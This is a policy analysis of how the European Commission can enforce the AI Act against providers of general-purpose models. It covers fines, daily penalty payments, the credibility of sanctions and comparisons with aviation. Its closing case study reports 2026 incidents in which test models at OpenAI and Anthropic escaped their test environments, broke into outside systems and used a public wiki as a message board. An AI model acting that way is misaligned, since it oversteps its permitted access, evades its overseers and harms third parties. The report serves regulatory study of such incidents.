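The European Commission's text of Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Turnover is income from sales before costs, so a provider that makes a loss can still face a large fine.

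The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that figure the fixed sum governs, and above it the percentage does.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 548 |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 18 |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 11 |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 11 |
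| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 11 |

A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue for any company. The ceiling is much heavier for small providers because it is €15 million whenever that is more than 3% of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory owe a year and a half of revenue, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

In December 2026, the last complete financial year is 2025. Press reports from early 2026 put OpenAI's revenue for that year at about $13 billion, which gives a ceiling of roughly $390 million, and Anthropic's at about $4.5 billion, which gives roughly $135 million. Audited accounts may differ from these figures, but each additional $1 billion of turnover raises the ceiling by only $30 million.

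Article 101 does not specify whether the "preceding" year is the one before the breach or the one before the Commission's decision. The year before the decision is more likely, since EU competition law uses it. If a company's revenue doubles every year and the decision comes two years after the breach, using that year would make the maximum fine four times as large.

Article 101 also refers to the turnover of "providers" without mentioning parent companies. In competition and data protection cases, EU courts count the turnover of the whole corporate group, but those laws use the term "undertaking", which Article 101 does not. If a developer with a turnover of €300 million belongs to a group with €40 billion, the ceiling is either €15 million or €1.2 billion, depending on whether the group's turnover counts, and the developer would contest the larger figure.

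A third uncertainty is whether the 3% cap applies to each breach or to all of a provider's breaches together. If a provider neglected its risk assessment and later refused access to the model, fining it in two separate decisions might double the total.

### From the ceiling to the amount

The Commission must first establish that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider is negligent if it should have noticed the breach but did not. The Code of Practice makes negligence easier to prove because it lists loss of control among the risks that providers should assess. A provider that left this risk out could hardly argue that it had no reason to look for it.

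In setting the fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate and appropriate. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 101 does not list the provider's profit from the infringement, earlier infringements or cooperation with the investigation as factors. The Commission could still consider profit, since a fine that leaves the provider better off is not dissuasive.

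The Commission must also take into account any binding commitments under Article 93(3) and any commitments in a code of practice. This gives providers a reason to sign the Code, but Article 101 does not require the Commission to lower the fine. If a provider signed the Code, promised a particular test and never ran it, the Commission could treat the promise as evidence that the provider knew what it should have done.

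A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the decision. EU courts can normally only uphold or annul a Commission decision, but here the Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU courts have rarely increased fines in competition cases, so the risk of an increase seldom discourages a company from appealing.

### The procedure before a fine

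The Commission can open formal proceedings on its own initiative or after a complaint from a company that builds on the model. Before dropping a case that began with such a complaint, it must let the complainant comment.

If the European Commission continues with a case, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence, and the Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

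The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. There are two levels of access:

- The provider itself receives every document that the findings mention, after the Commission has removed business secrets and other confidential information.
- Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the documents in full. They may not be employees of the provider, and they may not show it what they have read.

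Neither group can see the Commission's internal documents. The restriction protects competitors and business customers who have supplied evidence, but in a technical case the provider's engineers, who know the model best, may have to answer a criticism without seeing all the data behind it. The outside experts have one week to request a version that the provider can read.

PPC Land (2026) reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the March draft's rules on evaluating models gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The adopted regulation lets a provider raise concerns about the independence of outside evaluators, but adds no procedure for disputing the access itself. A provider that considers a demand excessive must either ask an EU court to suspend it or refuse and risk the fine.

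The five-year limitation period for fines restarts when the Commission requests information or access to a model, invites a provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. If a provider gives the Commission a misleading answer on 1 March 2027 and the Commission does nothing, its power to fine ends on 1 March 2032. If the Commission instead requests documents on 1 June 2031, a new period runs until 1 June 2036. A further request in 2035 would restart the period again, but the power would still end on 1 March 2037, ten years after the answer. Time spent on a court challenge to the Commission's decision does not count towards the limit.

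Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts the five years, and the regulation sets no maximum for the total collection period.

### Comparing the fine with the gain

The standard economic test of a penalty goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. A company that cares only about money will comply if

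**p × F > G**

where *p* is the probability that the authority discovers the breach, proves it and imposes a fine, *F* is the size of the fine, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

Consider a provider with a turnover of €5 billion that is about to release a model with systemic risk. A proper risk assessment would take two more months. The provider skips it and releases the model early. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

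- The model earns €50 million a month after running costs, and the provider would never recover the income lost by waiting. The gain is therefore €100 million.
- The provider puts the probability of a fine at 25%.
- The Commission would impose the maximum, €150 million.

The expected fine is 25% of €150 million, or €37.5 million. The provider comes out €62.5 million ahead on average, so the fine does not deter it. It would do so only if the probability of being fined rose above 67% or the fine exceeded €400 million, which is 8% of turnover and far above the legal limit.

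Delay weakens the fine further. If the provider expects to pay three years after the release and discounts future payments at 8% a year, the maximum fine is equivalent to only €119 million on the day of release. The probability then has to exceed 84%.

The next table shows how early the provider would have to release the model for the breach to be profitable, again assuming the maximum fine but ignoring the delay in payment.

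| Probability of a fine | Expected fine | Early release becomes profitable after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €15 million | 9 days |
| 25% | €37.5 million | 23 days |
| 50% | €75 million | 46 days |
| 100% | €150 million | 91 days |

These periods are probably too long. Duration is one of the factors in setting a fine under Article 101, so the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a breach of nine days. In this example, a long breach is harder to deter than a short one, because the fine stops growing once it reaches the ceiling while the gain increases every month.

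Company size matters less than the ceilings suggest, because a larger provider will usually also earn more from an early release. For a provider with a turnover of €40 billion, a 25% chance of the maximum fine of €1.2 billion would outweigh a gain of €100 million. But if the gain is 2% of turnover, as in the example, the chance of the maximum fine must exceed 67% to outweigh it for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, the chance need only exceed 40%, because the fixed €15 million ceiling is 5% of its turnover.

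The formula leaves out several ways a breach can hurt the provider. A public finding that it neglected safety could drive away business customers, and the investigation would occupy its managers and engineers for months. The formula also leaves out some benefits of the breach, such as the investors and long-term customers a provider can attract by releasing a model before a rival. These may be worth far more than two months' income. Many breaches also involve no calculation, and a provider that forgot to update a document needs a reminder more than the threat of a fine.

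The example depends heavily on the assumed 25% probability, and no record yet exists from which to estimate the real figure. The Commission can influence this probability, but raising the ceiling would require new legislation. Each additional ten percentage points would add €15 million to the expected fine in the example. Increasing the probability requires people who can test models and prove a breach. In a recital to their July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council said that the Commission should give the AI Office enough money, equipment and permanent staff with technical expertise.

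### Payments for each day of delay

A fine punishes a breach that has already happened. If the provider continues the breach after paying, it owes nothing more until the Commission completes a new case. A periodic penalty payment prevents this by charging the provider for every day until it complies.

Article 101 lists factors for "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but its first sentence gives the Commission power to impose only fines. The implementing regulation also mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits, but it does not create a power to impose them either.

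Article 101's mention of daily payments is weak support for a power to impose them, because EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty and the article sets neither a maximum for the payments nor the grounds for imposing them. The Commission could argue that the article would not mention the payments unless it allowed them, but the mention may well be left over from an earlier draft or another law. The July amendments weaken the argument further, because the legislators spelled out a power to impose daily payments for AI products but left Article 101 unchanged.

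That power is in *Article 75c*, which caps the payments at "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. The article also requires the payments to be proportionate, which excludes reading the ambiguous last words as 5% of a whole year's turnover every day. At that rate, a company would owe more than its annual revenue within three weeks. *Article 76* of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a similar but more clearly worded cap of 5% of "average daily worldwide annual turnover".

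On the sensible reading, a company with a turnover of €5 billion earns an average of €13.7 million a day and could owe up to €685,000 for each day of delay. After 219 days, the total would exceed the maximum fine of 3% of turnover. This period is the same for every company with a turnover above €500 million, because both limits are then percentages of turnover.

The daily payment alone would not always be enough. In the early-release example, the model earns about €1.6 million a day, more than twice the maximum payment. But the company owes the payments for as long as it delays, with no overall limit, so it cannot count on a low probability of getting caught. Combined with a fine, the payments would make a long refusal much less attractive.

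### What the new powers reach

The July amendments added four articles on the AI Office's supervision of AI products. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, summarises them:

- **Article 75a** gives the AI Office powers of inspection.
- **Article 75b** allows it to make a company's commitments binding.
- **Article 75c** covers decisions that a company has broken the rules, fines and periodic penalty payments.
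- **Article 75d** protects the company's right to defend itself.

They apply to products that a provider builds on its own model, with some exceptions. The European Commission's text of Article 75 also covers AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, no matter who developed the underlying model.

The AI Office can use daily payments to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer questions correctly, carry out corrective actions or keep a binding commitment. It can also use them to enforce a decision that the company has broken the rules. If such a decision orders a correction, it must set a reasonable period for compliance, which makes it closer to an aviation finding with a deadline than anything in Article 101.

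The law is also clearer about binding commitments for products than for models. *Article 75c* expressly allows both a fine and daily payments when a company breaks a commitment about a product, but it is unclear whether breaking one about a model is grounds for a fine at all.

Article 99 of the Act sets the fines for products. The usual maximum is again 3% of turnover or €15 million, but it rises to 7% or €35 million for banned practices and falls to 1% or €7.5 million for false information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. The start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000 for an ordinary breach involving its chatbot, but up to €15 million for one involving the model behind it.

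Suppose a provider refuses to let the AI Office inspect records about its chatbot, and also refuses to open the underlying model for an evaluation. The Office can impose a payment for each day the provider refuses the inspection. Based on OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025, that payment could reach about $1.8 million a day. For the refused evaluation, the Commission can impose only a fine.

The Commission might also try to use *Article 75c* for breaches concerning the model, since that article allows fines for infringing "any applicable provision" of the Act. The Commission would probably lose in court, because Article 75 limits the AI Office's role here to obligations "in relation to" AI systems.

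It also cannot simply add up fines under different laws. Under a recital in the amendments, for products on the largest platforms, authorities should take account of final fines for the same conduct under other EU or national rules to keep the total proportionate.

Rijo reported that on 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules on the detailed procedure for product cases. It opened them for consultation and planned to adopt them before the end of the year. The rules would again allow the five-year limitation period to restart, up to a maximum of ten years, and give access to the full file only through outside advisers.

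### Fines in aviation

European aviation law allows higher fines than Article 101, but as a supplement to action against the certificate. Article 84 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which EASA's *SECTION I* (2018) reproduces, lets the Commission fine a company that holds an EASA certificate or has made a declaration to EASA. EASA must first request the fine, and the company must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently.

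| | AI model | AI product under the AI Office | EASA certificate or declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 101 | *Article 75c* | Article 84 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually the same; 7% or €35 million for banned practices; lower limits for small companies | 4% of income or turnover |
| Maximum daily payment | No explicit power | 5% of average daily turnover | 2.5% of average daily income or turnover |
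| Condition that other measures are unsuitable | No | No | Yes |

A fine of 4% of annual revenue equals nearly 15 days' revenue. Daily payments are lower in aviation, so they take 584 days to exceed the maximum fine, compared with 219 days for an AI product.

Article 84 mainly covers companies that EASA supervises directly, such as aircraft designers and maintenance organisations based outside the EU. It does not cover most EU airlines, because national authorities certify them and national law governs their fines.

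The Commission may use Article 84 only when the other measures in aviation law are "inadequate or disproportionate". A fine could be appropriate if suspending a certificate would do far more harm than the breach. For example, an aircraft designer might repeatedly send EASA incomplete records about a minor part. Suspending its approval could disrupt every airline that depends on its technical support, whereas a fine would fall on the designer alone. The same reasoning favours fining the provider of a widely used AI model over having the model withdrawn, unless the breach makes the model dangerous.

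The Commission's 2012 procedural rules, reproduced in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Fines and Penalties* (2020), describe fines as part of a more "graduated response" than withdrawing a certificate. Those rules implemented the previous aviation safety law. Article 84 of the current law requires the Commission to adopt new ones, including a detailed method for calculating fines. Article 101 of the AI Act requires procedural rules but not a method of calculation.

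Under the 2012 rules, EASA had to give the company a deadline to comply voluntarily and close the case if the company met it. The company could request an oral hearing. EASA then had 12 months from the start of the case to send the Commission a report and, if it found a breach, propose an amount. The criteria for the amount included the company's good faith, its cooperation, whether it had repeated the breach, and earlier sanctions. A company that withheld information faced a separate daily payment of up to 0.5% of its average daily turnover.

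An AI provider has no equivalent right to end a case by complying. The Commission may close proceedings if the provider corrects the breach, but it may also impose a fine for the period before the correction. This is stricter than the aviation procedure, and probably has to be. An airline that corrects a breach at the last moment still has to satisfy inspectors at the next audit. If an AI provider could always avoid a fine by correcting the breach, it could release a model early, keep the extra income and complete its risk assessment only when the Commission opened a case.

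It is unclear how often, if ever, the European Commission has fined a company under Article 84. The *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), which evaluates EASA's work from 2018 to 2022, lists product certification, rulemaking and standardisation as the agency's core tasks. A small number of fines would not prove that fines fail to deter, because a certificate holder has a stronger reason to comply than avoiding a fine. Boeing's proposed $3.1 million fine, for example, was probably small compared with the cost of its production cap.

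## Choosing a sanction the provider will believe

A fine or a market ban deters a provider only if it is credible, meaning that the provider expects the Commission to impose it if a breach continues. Once a breach has happened, the Commission must either impose the sanction, with all its side effects, or back down.

### The choice after the breach

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) studied threats that would hurt both sides, such as a costly strike over a few cents in wages. The threatener hopes never to carry out such a threat, and if it fails to deter, carrying it out only adds to the damage. Schelling concluded that the threat works only if the other side can see that the threatener would have a reason to carry it out afterwards.

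For a regulator, this condition amounts to a simple inequality:

**H > U + A + D**

- *H* is the harm the sanction would prevent, including later breaches it would discourage.
- *U* is the cost to the people and companies that use the product.
- *A* is the cost to the authority itself, such as staff time, litigation and the damage to its standing if a court annuls the decision.
- *D* is the cost to its government, for example in a trade dispute. For the Commission, this means the EU and its member states.

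Suppose a provider hosts a model that can operate other computers without human approval, and the provider's risk assessment omits loss of control. If the Commission does nothing, the model will cause an expected €1,000 million of harm in the EU over the next year. The Commission considers withdrawing the model, disabling only its ability to operate other computers, or imposing a fine. All figures are invented and in millions of euros.

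| Sanction | H | U | A | D | H minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total withdrawal | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50 | 400 | −950 |
| Partial restriction | 700 | 200 | 30 | 150 | +320 |
| Fine | 150 | 0 | 20 | 80 | +50 |

The Commission could threaten a total withdrawal, but the provider can work out that withdrawal would cost nearly twice the harm it would prevent. At the same costs, the threat would be credible only if the expected harm exceeded €1.95 billion. Even then, the Commission would prefer the partial restriction if the provider accepted it. Withdrawal would prevent the remaining 30% of the harm at an extra cost of €1.57 billion, which is worthwhile only if the total harm exceeds about €5.2 billion.

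The fine passes the test because users lose nothing when it is imposed, but it leaves the dangerous function in place. It may also be too small to change the provider's behaviour, as in the early-release example. A useful sanction therefore has to be one the Commission would impose and the provider would want to avoid.

Nobody can estimate these costs this precisely in a real case, but the provider needs only a rough idea of whether the Commission would lose more than it gained.

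### Making a threat believable

Schelling's 1966 chapter on military strategy, *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes threats that people believe at once from those that need support and those that will look like bluffs. Few airlines would doubt that an authority will ground an aircraft with a dangerous defect. A threat to withdraw an AI model that thousands of European companies use every day looks much more like a bluff.

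One remedy is to leave little discretion. If the trigger for a sanction is vague, both sides will look for a way around it, because neither wants the damage. Schelling therefore recommends tying threats to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones. At Yale, for example, instructors could not change a grade once the university had recorded it, so students gained nothing by pressing them. The automatic rise from level 2 to level 1 similarly protects aviation inspectors from pressure.

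For AI providers, a refused evaluation is a much clearer trigger than "serious and substantiated concern". This strengthens the earlier case for publishing a policy on refused access.

Another remedy is to divide a large threat into smaller ones. In Schelling's example, the recipient of foreign aid may not believe a threat to end all of it, because that would hurt both governments. A threat to make a small cut for each misuse of funds is believable, and the first few cuts make the threat of later ones more believable. The Commission could likewise restrict one function of a model before asking the provider to stop new sales.

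Reputation also makes a threat more believable. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen, because it will face many other claimants who are watching. The Commission supervises dozens of providers, so giving way to one would weaken its position with the rest. This adds to *H*, but only if the other providers can see what the Commission did.

A failed American plan from 1950 illustrates the last point. The agency that distributed Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the others. Because it had not set the base amounts, nobody could tell whether it had raised or cut a country's allotment, so the plan was not credible from the start. Fines under Article 101 have a similar weakness as long as there is no published method for calculating them, because a provider that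 refuses to cooperate cannot tell how much the refusal added to its fine.

### Fines and the harm to others

Economists usually start with a different question, how to deter breaches at the lowest total cost. Catching and punishing offenders also costs money, as Becker points out in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the 1968 essay on which the earlier test of a fine is based. The best policy minimises the sum of the harm from offences and the costs of enforcement and punishment, so it will usually tolerate some offences.

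In Becker's analysis, a fine transfers money from the offender to someone else, so society loses almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. Most other punishments also hurt third parties. The public pays for prison guards and buildings, and withdrawing a model deprives its customers of a tool. This is a good reason to prefer a fine if it can be large enough and there is time to wait for it, but a fine cannot stop a danger that is already spreading.

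The theory also implies that, for offenders who are indifferent to risk, a 1% chance of a €1 billion fine deters as much as a 10% chance of €100 million, and the authority saves money by catching fewer of them. The AI Act's ceiling on fines prevents the Commission from going far in trading detection for larger fines. Becker also notes that severe punishments may make judges and juries unwilling to convict. The probability of punishment then falls, and the deterrent effect can disappear.

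### Persuasion first, then escalation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid" that combines mild and severe sanctions. The regulator handles most cases at the base, by persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. It returns to persuasion when the company cooperates.

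A regulator whose only power is to revoke licences is weak, because it can't use such a drastic sanction for ordinary breaches and companies know this. But a regulator with only mild sanctions has nothing stronger to use against a company that keeps refusing to comply. Companies can also gain by prolonging negotiations, which postpones the cost of compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite would remove this gain by increasing penalties and inspections while a company holds out.

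Starting gently can also produce better information. Braithwaite saw safety managers at coal mines take inspectors aside, show them a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask them to insist on a repair. Safety researchers at an AI developer might do the same if they think the AI Office is reasonable. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite adds that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. General-purpose AI fits that description fairly well, but Braithwaite also warns in the paper that companies acting purely for profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades.

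*Responsive Regulation* claims that a regulator with a more severe final sanction can resolve more cases by persuasion. If so, the AI Office is less able to persuade providers in its dialogues because it has no licence to revoke. The supporting evidence is thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or shutting down broadcasters, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. Such powers may go unused because companies fear them or because the agency is unwilling to act.

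Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found gradual escalation difficult in practice, and suggests that the idea appeals to them partly because it endorses their professional autonomy. This autonomy conflicts with Schelling's advice to limit discretion. Automatic escalation in European aviation is a workable compromise because inspectors still judge the breach and the plan.

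### Evidence from air pollution rules

The best measurements of escalating enforcement come from industrial plants in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can classify a plant as a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and higher fines. One Texas oil refinery received this status after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak in 2011. The next year, it received twice the usual fine for a minor release similar to earlier ones. The classification ended in 2013, after the refinery made two investments in pollution control.

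Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of individual plants, covering nearly all US plants in highly polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. They first estimated how costly fines, inspections, violator status and investments in cleaner equipment are to plants, then simulated how plants would behave under different rules.

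In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that fining all violators at the same rate, with total fines unchanged, would raise pollution damage by 164%. Keeping damage at its actual level without escalation would require 519% higher fines. Escalation works better because the EPA does not know what compliance would cost each plant. Plants that can fix the problem cheaply can do so early and pay little, while those that delay face the threat of higher fines. According to the working paper, even steeper escalation would have had only a small effect.

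These results support escalation, but they come from a model in which plant operators weigh costs and benefits, not from an experiment. The sanctions studied were higher fines and closer scrutiny, so the results do not show whether a regulator needs the power to close a business. The EPA could learn from many small breaches, whereas a single breach by an AI provider might cause very large harm. If the first breach could be irreversible, such as publishing dangerous weights, the Commission should not start with the mildest sanction and wait.

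### A checklist for the regulator

Seven questions help to predict whether a provider will believe in a particular sanction:

1. **Is the power legally certain?** A provider will discount an order that a court is likely to annul.
2. **Can the Commission prove the breach in time?** Proof that arrives after the harm supports only punishment.
3. **Can somebody carry out the order?** The provider may refuse, or may no longer control the model.
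4. **Can the Commission make it partial?** A narrower order usually costs users less.
5. **Can the Commission reverse it?** If a mistake is easy to undo, the Commission can act on weaker evidence.
6. **Who else does it hurt?** Harm to customers and other countries makes the Commission more hesitant.
7. **Has an authority used it before?** Earlier use shows willingness and may have settled legal doubts.

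The table applies these questions to eight measures. It assumes a hosted model, except in the row on open weights.

| Measure | Legal power | Proof in time | Execution | Partial? | Reversible? | Others hurt | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Clear | No breach to prove | Provider must answer or risk a fine | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody | August 2026 |
| Publicity | Clear, within confidentiality rules | Needs firm evidence | Commission can act alone | Yes | Barely | Customers and investors, if the claim is wrong | General warning, September 2026 |
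| Binding commitments | Clear, but the penalty for breaking them is not | No breach to prove | Provider must make an offer | Yes | Yes | Few people | EU competition law |
| Delay of a new release | Doubtful | Hard before release | Provider must hold the model back | Yes | Yes | Customers waiting for the model | Limited release at US request, June 2026 |
| Restriction of one capability | Clear, though the Act does not define "restrict" | Feasible if tests reveal the danger | Provider must act, or risk a fine | Yes | Yes | Users of that capability | No known EU case |
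| Full withdrawal | Clear, if "necessary and appropriate" | Needs strong evidence | Provider must act, or risk a fine | No | Mostly; some customers may not return | All EU customers | Similar effect under other laws in Italy and the US |
| Recall of open weights | Unclear for copies outside the provider's control | Often too late | Not feasible | No | Yes, by republishing | People who built on the model | No known case |
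| Fine | Clear | Slow; needs intent or negligence | Hard without assets or business in the EU | Yes | Yes, by refund | Almost nobody | X, under the Digital Services Act |

Restricting one capability is the best option overall, because the Commission has a clear power to request it and most customers can keep using the model. Its main weakness is that the provider must cooperate, but a provider has less reason to resist losing one function than losing its whole European market.

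Delaying a new release would disrupt users even less, since nobody depends on a model that isn't available yet. Like the Boeing cap, a delay limits a company's growth and leaves its current business alone. But the Commission's legal power is weakest here, as explained earlier.

A seemingly mild information request can lead to a stronger sanction. If the provider ignores the deadline, the Commission can prove that breach without testing the model. Cornelißen reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers at the end of August 2026, mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with it. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency.

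### European customers depend on US models

Many European companies have built their products on American models, so withdrawing a model would hurt them first. They would probably also lobby against the withdrawal, which would help the provider. This objection is strong against a sudden, complete withdrawal of a popular model, but much weaker against restricting one function or limiting new customers.

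The Commission can also reduce the dependence before it needs to act. Cornelißen advises developers to design their software so that they can change models through configuration, and suggests that project managers test a fallback once, either a second provider or a model they host themselves. If such preparation cut the cost to users in the earlier example from €1.5 billion to €500 million, the total cost of withdrawal would fall to €950 million, just below the harm prevented. The provider would then have to take the threat seriously without any change in the law.

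Preparation has its own costs. A second American provider would not help if a dispute affected all American providers. European or self-hosted models would be safer in that case, but they may be less capable. Customers will remain dependent for some uses whatever they do.

### US retaliation and the fine on X

The European Commission's €120 million fine on the social network X is the best test of its willingness to confront a US technology company. The fine, imposed on 5 December 2025, was the first under the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists breaches including deceptive paid "blue checkmarks" and an advertising archive that was neither transparent nor reliably accessible.

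Later that month, the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act. *Trump administration bars 5 prominent Europeans from the U.S* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the administration accused them of pressuring American companies to censor speech. The accusation concerned pressure on platforms in general, and Breton had left the Commission more than a year before the fine. The State Department said it could bar others if they "do not reverse course", according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*.

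Bloomberg's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025) cites an analyst who thought the escalation could affect trade talks and more than $400 billion of transatlantic digital trade. A travel ban also affects officials personally, and one who expects to lose access to the United States after leaving office may hesitate over a decision that is good for the EU as a whole.

X, its owner Elon Musk and xAI Holdings challenged the fine at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. On 24 September, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in the case, arguing that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The next day, the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine and did not expect the case to harm wider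 relations with Washington, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

The Commission imposed the fine on a company with a powerful owner and was still defending it more than nine months later, despite the US response, which makes future fines more believable. But the decision followed a two-year investigation, and the sum was modest for such a large dispute. A provider might conclude that the Commission will fine it eventually, without expecting to have its model taken off the market next month.

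A stricter sanction can still be worthwhile when retaliation would make a milder one not worth imposing. In the invented example, the fine would stop being worthwhile if its cost to the EU and its governments rose from €80 million to more than €130 million. The partial restriction would still be worthwhile at a cost of up to €470 million, because it prevents much more harm. If the Commission expects a diplomatic dispute whatever it does, it has some reason to choose a measure that removes the danger.

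The reason for the sanction may also matter. The US government itself restricted two Anthropic models over security fears in June 2026. It could still object to a European restriction based on tests of a dangerous capability, but it would find it harder to call it censorship.

### Providers that delay or leave

A provider can respond to European rules by withholding its products. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release in the EU its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, because European regulation was unpredictable.

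The credibility test applies to these threats too. Suppose the provider with a turnover of €5 billion earns a quarter of it in the EU and keeps half of that after running costs. Leaving the EU would cost it about €625 million a year, more than four times the maximum fine of €150 million. It probably would not leave to avoid one fine, but it might if it expected repeated fines or duties it could not meet.

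A threat to delay a model's EU release is easier to believe. If the new model earns €50 million a month worldwide after running costs, with a quarter of that from the EU, a two-month delay there costs the provider €25 million. Europeans lose access for those two months, but the provider gains time to complete its risk assessment. The delay is a real loss for Europe if the provider spends it waiting for an answer from the AI Office. Clear guidance and quick replies from the Office would remove that reason for waiting.

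A model withheld from the EU can still harm Europeans. Somebody elsewhere can use it to attack European computers, and people can easily copy published weights across borders. If a provider leaves the EU, its departure may therefore reduce the Commission's influence more than it reduces the danger.

### Publicity and lost customers

For some providers, losing business customers after a public finding may be worse than a fine. The pollution study gives some support for this. Blundell and colleagues estimated that being a high priority violator cost a plant, on average, the equivalent of a $10,900 fine every quarter, not counting the extra fines and inspections. They suggest that the status may damage the plant's reputation and its relations with the local community, but they did not measure this directly.

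Publicity is also an unusually easy sanction to impose because it needs no cooperation from the provider, but its effect is harder to control. The Commission cannot choose how many customers will leave, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the original accusation. Publishing details of a weakness may also help attackers exploit it before the provider repairs it.

Some companies may welcome a public fight. When X announced its appeal, it published what Agence Europe called a "vitriolic attack". A provider whose customers dislike regulation could use criticism from Brussels as advertising. The provider of a free model with millions of private users may lose few of them over a deficient risk assessment.

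Publicity works best alongside formal powers. Customers have more reason to trust a finding if the provider has had a chance to answer it, and a binding commitment gives them something specific to check. The Commission could publish the commitment and its deadline, so both customers and officials would notice if the provider missed the deadline.

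## A worked case: the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, AI models being tested internally at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. The incidents became the first test of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because the companies disclosed them only days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. By 6 December, the Commission had demanded information from both companies but had not opened formal proceedings against either.

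### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

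At the end of July, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. In its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company counted four incidents. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Two more OpenAI cases emerged in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

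OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had filed no report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. On the wiki case, Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not filed one. Euractiv's version is probably more reliable because it treats the three cases separately. The confirmation Cornelißen cites may have been about the Hugging Face report.

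### From the first requests to the expected proceedings

Two days before the powers began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* distinguishes two sets of requests:

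- **Security:** some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect a model against theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.
- **Copyright:** more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Other reports say only that more than 30 companies received requests. That figure probably refers to the companies asked about copyright, so fewer had to answer questions about security.

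On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order". He also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but no request to restrict or withdraw one followed.

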